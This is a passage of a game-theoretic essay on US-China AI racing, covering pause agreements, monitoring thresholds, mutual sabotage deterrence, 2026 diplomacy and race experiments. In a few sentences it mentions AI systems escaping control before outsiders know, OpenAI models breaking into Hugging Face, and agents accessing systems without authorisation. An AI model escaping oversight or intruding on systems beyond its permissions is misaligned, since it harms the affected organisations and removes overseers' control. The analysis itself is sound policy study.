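| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both restrain; both race |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Stag hunt | Both restrain |

The outcome changes at two levels of danger. The lower level is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 here, the profit growth that the companies give up by slowing down together. They would rather race if the danger is below this level. The upper level is (1 − g)α, or 1 here, the growth that a company gives up by slowing down alone. If the danger is above that, a company slightly ahead at the safe level would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival kept racing, so a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium.

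In the middle row, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma if they choose only once. If they choose repeatedly and each can see what the other is doing, the prospect of a race can keep both at the safe pace. They can also end up racing, so they still have to trust each other. Faster safety research lowers both levels, to 0.1 and 0.2 if g rises to 0.9.

In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a company that starts ahead holds back until the follower catches up, before both settle into the safe pace. If safety research is too far behind, the leader races forever instead. An American government that wanted to keep its lead during a slowdown would need a different agreement from the one this strategy describes.

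Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company sees its rival's models only when the rival releases them, after a fixed delay. A company can race in secret during the delay and keep the lead it builds. When the danger is between the two levels, restraint can last only if the delay is short enough. With the values in the table, the longest delay that allows restraint is 0.09 units of time at a danger of 0.6 and 0.61 units at a danger of 0.9. In one unit, a company at full speed multiplies its profit by about seven if its rival stands still. Once the danger reaches 1, restraint can last whatever the delay.

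They suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. Governments would find this harder to accept, and a secret military system might never be released publicly. The model also assumes that an unreleased system earns nothing and endangers nobody. In practice, such a system could speed up its owner's research, which would make cheating more attractive, or escape control before any outsider knew it existed.

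### An agreement that runs out of time

The time a country has to respond to cheating can shrink even while both sides keep their word. *Agreements Have a Clock* shows this with a model in which two countries pause frontier development while the supply of computing power keeps doubling every six months. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on from the start, the follower has less and less to learn from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up. After a year of joint pause, the gap in capability is the same, but the follower has four times the computing power and could close the gap in 8.6 months. After two years, it could do so in 5.7 months.

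The paper puts survival at 1 and control of AI at 4, with each country getting half the control if both make the same move. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are

R = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2

P = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its programme and both get P. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time reaches (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.7/2.2, or 32%. At that level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still have a 68% chance of success.

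When there is less time, inspectors have to work more intensively to reach 32%. Each country will accept inspections only if they reduce its payoff by at most 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from joint restraint and a joint race.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost | Better than a joint race (1.0)? |
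|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. The date depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
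| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | It never holds |

In the last row, an agreement between near equals is at risk because the follower depends on its own research. It does not slow down as it approaches the leader, so it catches up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring could still save the agreement, because the countries would then need only 3.5 months of warning at the start.

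The paper compares its results with Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified pause from 2035 to 2040. In the example, even the 31.8 months with cheap monitoring is about half the five years that Plan A requires. The payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, so the paper does not claim to predict how long a treaty would last. It also treats a country as the loser once its rival passes the frozen frontier. In the same example, a leader that did nothing until the pause ended at month 36 would still reach the most advanced level of AI first, at month 39.6. If only reaching that level first matters, the follower gains little by cheating, and the agreement could last much longer.

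The agreement expires because computing power accumulates during the pause. If the two countries also froze their computing power, then at the end of the second year the follower would still need 12 months to catch up, unless its algorithms had improved. This is a reason to include chip production in a pause, as the hardwired pause does.

The agreement also depends on the victim's willingness to restart. Under the payoffs above, the victim would restart, because a joint race (1.0) is better than waiting while the rival advances (0.6). A more dangerous race makes joint restraint more valuable but weakens the threat that enforces it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather wait than restart, and the follower could cheat without being punished. Safety research during the pause makes the race less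 dangerous, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

### Sabotage as a punishment

Racing in response to a breach is slow, and it is useless against a country that has already won. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a faster punishment called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a country makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack or physically destroy data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to mutual assured destruction, which deterred the nuclear superpowers from attacking each other. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a stable version of MAIM would require clear rules of escalation, openness about AI infrastructure and data centres built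 away from cities.

In the one-shot RAND example with a shared cost of 1, R = 6, T = 7, P = 5 and S = 3. Suppose that sabotage stops a country that races alone and restores joint restraint, but also lowers the racer's payoff by 3, so that it gets 3 instead of 7. Racing alone is then worse than joint restraint if the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 25%, so the threat can deter racing even if sabotage attempts would often fail.

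The rival must also be willing to attack. Suppose an attack reduces the rival's payoff by k, which includes the risk of retaliation, so that attacking is worth 6 − k. Joining the race is worth 5, so a rival that can still join attacks only if k is below 1. If it is too late to join, the rival gets 3 by losing, so it attacks if k is below 3. The threat of sabotage is therefore most believable when the rival can no longer join the race, but by then it may be too late to stop the other side.

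### Whether states would carry out the threat

In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In the example, the risk of nuclear war would raise k far above 3. He also argues that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the attack.

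This objection is strong against any plan to destroy a whole national AI programme, but weaker against covert operations that spoil one training run, which demand much less of the attacker. But the victim can repair the damage and improve its security, so the attacker would have to keep succeeding. Covert sabotage is probably more useful for delaying a rival than for stopping one.

Other critics doubt that the two sides would know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that AI development has no line as obvious as the one a nuclear attack crosses. *Refining MAIM*, by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, says that deterrence requires a clear red line, a credible commitment to respond, and a response that harms the side that crosses it. It concludes that MAIM as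 proposed does not meet these conditions. Participants in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments had a similar problem when nobody knew where the threshold for disaster lay.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that each country could miss a real breakthrough, or misread ordinary activity and sabotage a rival that had kept its word. Such false alarms lower the value of restraint. In the example, racing alone is worth 5.4 if it carries a 40% chance of suffering sabotage. Restraint is worth 6 without false alarms, but a 20% chance of suffering the same damage by mistake lowers that to 5.4, and the threat no longer deters either country from racing.

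Mistakes could also start a war. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to such criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that states would probably threaten to sabotage dangerous projects whether or not anyone adopted MAIM as a policy. Agreed rules and other stabilising measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, since a government that feared for its survival might attempt an attack that had looked reckless beforehand. But it does not answer the objection that the attacks would fail, because clearer red lines would reduce false alarms without making hundreds of data centres easier to destroy.

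Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. Each country would promise not to attack the other's AI projects, but would watch them closely, keep up with their progress, and make its own society and infrastructure harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend resilience instead of limits on the pace of AI.

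Resilience changes the payoffs in ways that both help and hinder cooperation. A country that could withstand a rival's lead would lose less by restraining alone (S rises), which would make a stag hunt easier to solve. But well-protected data centres make cheating safer, because the rival can't punish it by sabotage (T stays high). Mazarr is less worried about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when one country wins everything. If he is right, the game will not end suddenly, and slower punishments will have time to work.

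### From mutual sabotage to cooperation

Hendrycks and colleagues treat sabotage as a response to racing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, Root (2026) models sabotage as a policy that the United States and China can choose from the start. The first of his models is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

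For example, suppose each country gains 3 from its own AI. Sabotage costs 1 to carry out, lowers the rival's payoff by 2, and is worth 2 to the saboteur because it cares about its relative position. If neither country sabotages the other, each gets 3. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. If both do, each gets 2. These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma at the start of the section on future races, with sabotage in place of racing.

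Root then adds the prospect of AGI "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition more intense and less stable. The weapons raise the stakes. In the example, if a breakthrough would let one country dominate the other, preventing it might be worth 5 instead of 2, and unilateral sabotage would then be worth 7. If pre-emptive strikes are possible, a country that expects an attack has a reason to strike first.

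Repetition makes matters worse, which is surprising because it makes cooperation possible under the folk theorem. That theorem assumes that the players return to the same game after each round. If damage in one round leaves a country weaker in the next, an early attack can bring a lasting advantage and reduce the victim's ability to punish it.

Finally, Root adds dangers that accumulate as AI develops, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. He finds that these could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation. In the simple example, suppose that any sabotage creates a shared danger that lowers each country's payoff by 1.5, perhaps because it drives both to hide their work and skip safety tests. Sabotaging alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperation, while mutual sabotage is worth 0.5 and being the only victim is worth −0.5. This makes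 the game a stag hunt. RAND's one-shot race model also becomes one when the shared harm is large enough.

### Whether sabotage turns the race into chicken

In a game of chicken, a country does worse if both race than if it gives way. Abraham and colleagues considered chicken unrealistic in their model, where it would require, for example, a slower country to be more likely to reach AGI first. But their model doesn't include sabotage, and adding it can produce chicken or several other games, depending on when countries expect attacks.

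The table starts from the same RAND example and subtracts 3 from the payoff of any country that suffers an attack. For simplicity, it assumes that a restrained country gains as much by stopping its rival as it loses by attacking.

| When sabotage happens | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Only against a country that races alone | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Stag hunt |
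| Only when both countries race | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 | Chicken |
| Whenever a country races | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Harmony |

If MAIM worked as intended, each country would expect sabotage if it raced, so neither would race and the game would be harmony. The game would instead be chicken if the countries expected sabotage only when both were racing, for instance because a country that held back would be too cautious to strike. Each would then want to be the only one racing.

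Even if the threat applies to every racer, carrying it out resembles a game of chicken. Suppose China detects an American project close to superintelligence and threatens to attack it. The United States wants China to back down, and China wants the United States to stop, but if neither gives way, both risk a war that is worse than either concession. Each can gain by convincing the other that it cannot give way, as a driver might by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. China could, for example, announce that it will attack automatically when a training run passes a certain size. This would make the threat more credible but leave less time to correct a false alarm.

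Nuclear deterrence has an advantage over MAIM because neither side gains by striking first if both could still retaliate after an attack. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that mutual assured destruction can be a stag hunt under this condition. Mazarr similarly argues that Cold War stability rested on each side's ability to strike back, whereas MAIM relies on the ability to strike first. If each country could disable the other's AI projects and neither could be sure of recovering, both would have a reason to attack early in a crisis.

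## What American and Chinese conduct suggests

No model can show how much Donald Trump or Xi Jinping wants to win, or how much either fears losing control of an AI system. The evidence has to come from what each government says about catastrophe, how highly it seems to value winning, and what it does when the other side holds back. By early December 2026 there was plenty of evidence on the first two points but almost none on the third, because neither government had held back.

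### Why the race itself proves little

A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt without trust both lead to a race, so racing is very weak evidence of which preferences a country has. The table starts from an even chance that a country has stag hunt rather than prisoner's dilemma preferences, then applies Bayes' rule, which weighs evidence by how likely it would be in each case. The likelihoods are made up to show the pattern.

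| What the country does | Likelihood in a prisoner's dilemma | Likelihood in a stag hunt | Resulting chance of a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 100% | 90% | 47% |
| Agrees to exchange warnings of accidents | 90% | 95% | 51% |
| Matches a pause by its rival | 10% | 60% | 86% |
| Does not match the pause | 90% | 40% | 31% |

In 2026 the two governments only turned down proposals for a slowdown. Countries in a prisoner's dilemma would do that, but so would a stag hunt player that distrusted its rival. To see whether one country would match a pause, the other would have to pause first, visibly. Even a matched pause would not be conclusive, since a country in a repeated prisoner's dilemma might match one to keep cooperation going.

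In a February essay quoted by CBS News (*U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*), Alex Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. He wrote that both countries would be safer with restraint, yet each speeds up "to avoid falling victim to the other". His description also fits a stag hunt, because it doesn't cover whether a country would race against a rival it knew to be restraining itself (T above R).

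### What Washington says about winning

In mid-September Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he meant this, he put a high value on winning and a low probability on catastrophe. Those beliefs produce a prisoner's dilemma, or deadlock if he was also confident of winning. He seemed to be, since he wrote that the United States was leading China "and all others", as the Associated Press reported.

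Other Republicans also spoke mainly about losing. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that rushing AI rules into law would mean losing the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Cruz was comparing racing alone (T) with restraining alone (S), and left out the case in which nobody builds killer robots. T is above S in all five games in the first section.

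Politicians also choose their words for an audience. To raise money for data centres or to bargain with Beijing, a president might talk about winning even if he or she would accept a joint pause. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told CBS News that the US government does think AI is risky, but that its first concern about China is technological competition.

Trump sounded less certain on 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he said that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details. At the same press conference, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade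 professor, told the newspaper that Washington appeared to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

If Cui is right, the United States resembles the leader in the earlier example, which was in a stag hunt as long as the agreement protected its lead. But guardrails need not slow anything down. Days earlier, Trump had told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. He also had a domestic reason to sound more careful, since he had replaced the White House's cyber director because of a series of technical outages. The remark is better evidence that he saw some danger in November than that he would give anything up to avoid it.

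### Why Beijing refuses a slowdown

Xi has spoken about the danger more directly than Trump. He warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, and a month later called on countries to work together to keep AI under human control. So he does not see AI as an ordinary arms race. But he did not say how likely a loss of control was, or what China would give up to prevent it.

Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, suggests in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Xi's warnings have not led to support for a slowdown because China does not think a crisis is imminent. He says American companies think recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop better AI, could soon speed up beyond human control. Chinese companies work on it too, but they have less computing power and slower progress, and they believe this takeoff is still far away. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, so they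 concentrate on securing supply chains and spreading AI through the economy. Their more immediate worries are deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, psychological dependence, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party.

A country can hold this view and still think superintelligence is very dangerous. Suppose China puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if anyone builds it, thinks a catastrophe would be 9 times as bad as winning is good, and would get an ordinary economic gain of 0.3 from racing. The game then depends on whether China expects superintelligence to arrive during the proposed slowdown.

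| China's view | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will certainly arrive if anyone races | 0 | −0.70 | −1.50 | −2.60 | Stag hunt |
| There is a 10% chance that it will | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.26 | Deadlock |

In the second row, the ordinary gain outweighs a danger that will probably not arise soon enough to matter. China would then refuse a slowdown even if it trusted the United States completely, but it might accept the same proposal a few years later.

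Chan sees limited signs that Beijing is starting to take large-scale dangers more seriously. In April the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model much more capable of carrying out cyberattacks. The head of China's main security agency later issued a rare warning that critical infrastructure was vulnerable. Chinese state media widely covered the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company. A senior official of the Cyberspace Administration cited such incidents when he warned of "extreme loss of control".

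Believing that takeoff is near may not be enough to change China's position, though. At a forum in Hong Kong, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University said that recursive self-improvement had already begun but still opposed slowing down, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report from early December. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development came before everything else and wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. The three men advise the government but do not speak for it. Still, their remarks suggest Chan's explanation is incomplete, since someone who expects takeoff soon may also think standards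 can make it safe.

Beijing also distrusts the terms on offer. Wang says the Chinese government sees a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it some reason to think so. He called for a slower pace in a September essay, but he also wanted to keep American restrictions on chip sales and keep the lead of democracies "as large as possible". China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

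Such terms can turn a prisoner's dilemma into deadlock. Suppose superintelligence is near, and China sees a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 30% chance of winning if both countries race. With the same ratio of 9 to 1 and no ordinary gain from racing, a joint race is worth −0.83 to China. A safe slowdown that left its chance of winning at 30% would be worth −0.40, so China would prefer it to the race but would be tempted to cheat. A slowdown with chip restrictions that cut its chance of winning to 5% would be worth −0.90, so China would prefer to race. It would accept even those terms if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 6%. China's rejection of Amodei's plan is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a slowdown that did not lock in the American lead.

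Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that its safety rules bound its own companies. A country in a stag hunt might well ask for such proof, but so might one in a prisoner's dilemma, since it gains whenever its rival limits itself first. David Sacks, who doubts that anyone could verify a Chinese commitment, said that China had "already rejected" a slowdown. China has rejected the proposals made so far, but nobody has tested whether it would negotiate if Yuyuantantian's condition were met.

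### From the September agreement to the November talks

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government said that the two sides had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but the White House did not confirm this. The first exchange took place in September alongside trade talks, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described it as candid and constructive. Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither side agreed to slow AI development. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called the regular dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November.

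If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, the channel could keep Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country would likely trigger a notice. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

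Two countries in deadlock would still want such a channel, because neither gains from a war that starts by mistake. As long as a notice reveals little, this is a harmony game, except that the two countries must coordinate on the definitions. Agreeing to the channel is therefore weak evidence that either country would restrain its own development.

A very effective channel could weaken the case for restraint. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 3, R is 6 and T is 5, so the game is a stag hunt. If warnings halved the shared cost, T would rise to 6.5 and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. A joint race would be safer, with P rising from 3 to 4.5, but each country would now gain by racing while the other held back. A real channel would probably prevent too few accidents to have this effect. A channel could also build trust. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official,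 thinks the dialogue could be a confidence-building measure, but also that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Honest accident reports would be better evidence that a country reports accidents honestly than that it would keep to a pause.

In October an article by Yuyuantantian (玉渊谭天), *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed three topics for the next round of talks: a common scale of AI risks, rules on what each side must report and how quickly, and a larger role for other countries. The account also wanted the two sides to decide what would happen if one failed to report. Such a penalty would matter if a side had something to lose by reporting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release.

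On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that China's account of the meeting included a call for more coordination on AI safety but no mention of the chip restrictions. The scope of the incident channel was still unclear.

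Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. If both leaders simply fear that a machine could start a war, this is another harmony game. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its adversaries. If removing the human gives an army a decisive advantage in speed, each side would be tempted to do it, and the promise would face the same problem as a promise not to race. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI.

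The two governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, separately from the summit, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. It is unclear whether that round took place or what it produced. Three days before the scheduled date, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the next talks should cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. An agreement on that would be better evidence of the two countries' payoffs than the channel is, because a required test can delay a release.

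### Companies and factions as players

Most of the models treat the United States as one player, but in September 2026 its leading AI companies and its president disagreed about the pace of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, while Trump rejected it.

As in Gan's model, a company may support a rule that binds everyone but refuse to slow down first. The executives' calls therefore fit a prisoner's dilemma among the companies, but do not show that the United States as a whole is in a stag hunt with China, especially since Amodei wanted to keep the American lead.

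This division affects how far China can trust an American promise. Suppose China sees an 80% chance that Washington would adopt a limit in good faith, and an 80% chance that the companies would then comply. Its confidence in American restraint would be only 64%, below the 67% required in the first section's stag hunt with S = 0. On this view, Yuyuantantian's demand that Washington bind its own companies first is reasonable, whatever other motives lie behind it.

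The American government is divided too. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has also favoured sales. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, says that officials in Beijing blame divisions in the administration for the latest restrictions and so want to stay on good terms with Trump himself. If so, China does not treat the United States as one player either.

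American payoffs could also change even if the technology stayed the same. In the November midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A future government that shared her view would rank the outcomes differently from Trump's, and China has to allow for either kind of government when it considers a long agreement.

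Outsiders know less about disagreements in China. Its security officials stress cyberattacks and political control, while its AI companies want to close the gap with American models. Wang says many Chinese firms nevertheless agree that AI needs regulation. These positions are compatible, but they could conflict if the government had to decide whether to delay a Chinese model that was about to take the lead.

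Matt Sheehan, also of the Carnegie Endowment, suggests an approach that depends less on either country having a unified position. In "AI safety in parallel", as he calls it, each country would reduce the risks from its own AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. This works for precautions whose benefits to the country taking them outweigh the drawbacks, where the game is harmony. It cannot produce a slowdown that sacrifices a competitive advantage unless a government thinks that racing is too dangerous even when its rival races.

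### Experiments with people in a race

Neither government has tested the other with a pause, so researchers have studied how people behave in artificial races. In July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reported on 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more right away, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback. For someone who always chose unsafe development, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

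The results supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose safe development significantly more often than those facing 60%. A player's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured separately, also did not predict unsafe choices.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the fullest analyses, a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made one. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Players who made an unsafe choice in the first round also tended to make more later.

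The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. If both players had just chosen safe development, being further ahead made an unsafe choice less likely, but this result was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). If a player had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, being further ahead slightly raised the estimated chance of another unsafe choice. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

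A stag hunt player would copy its rival's last move if it took that move as a sign of the next one. Copying is also a common strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two games. A setback in the experiment harmed only the player who had taken the risk, which leaves out the shared danger that could make AI a stag hunt. The experiment does suggest that making a race riskier may not slow it down if each side is mainly responding to the other.

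Earlier simulation games were more realistic but produced less exact evidence. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of a game called *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players acted as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu, competing to build AI that would transform the world. An independent interviewer then asked the three lead facilitators what they had seen over almost 200 hours of play.

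The game facilitators recalled that players representing companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Theft of models or algorithms was among the most common events. Cooperation usually required a government to take charge of its companies, and deception was common even after the players had agreed to slow down. Yet the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals. The facilitators came to think that a successful agreement had to assure both democratic and non-democratic governments of their autonomy.

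These patterns suggest that governments and companies should be separate players in a model, and that a signed agreement may not end the mistrust. They are less useful for estimating how often real agreements would fail. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied on the facilitators' judgement. The game was also partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and its purpose and rules may have shaped what players did.

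Participants in either study were done when the race ended, whereas a government has intelligence agencies, advisers who disagree, voters or a ruling party to satisfy, and years in which to change course. The studies can identify reactions to look for in Washington and Beijing, such as copying a rival's last move, but not how strong those reactions would be. Role-playing a government is also hard. The facilitators found that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other, so there is little reason to expect them to predict what Xi would do.
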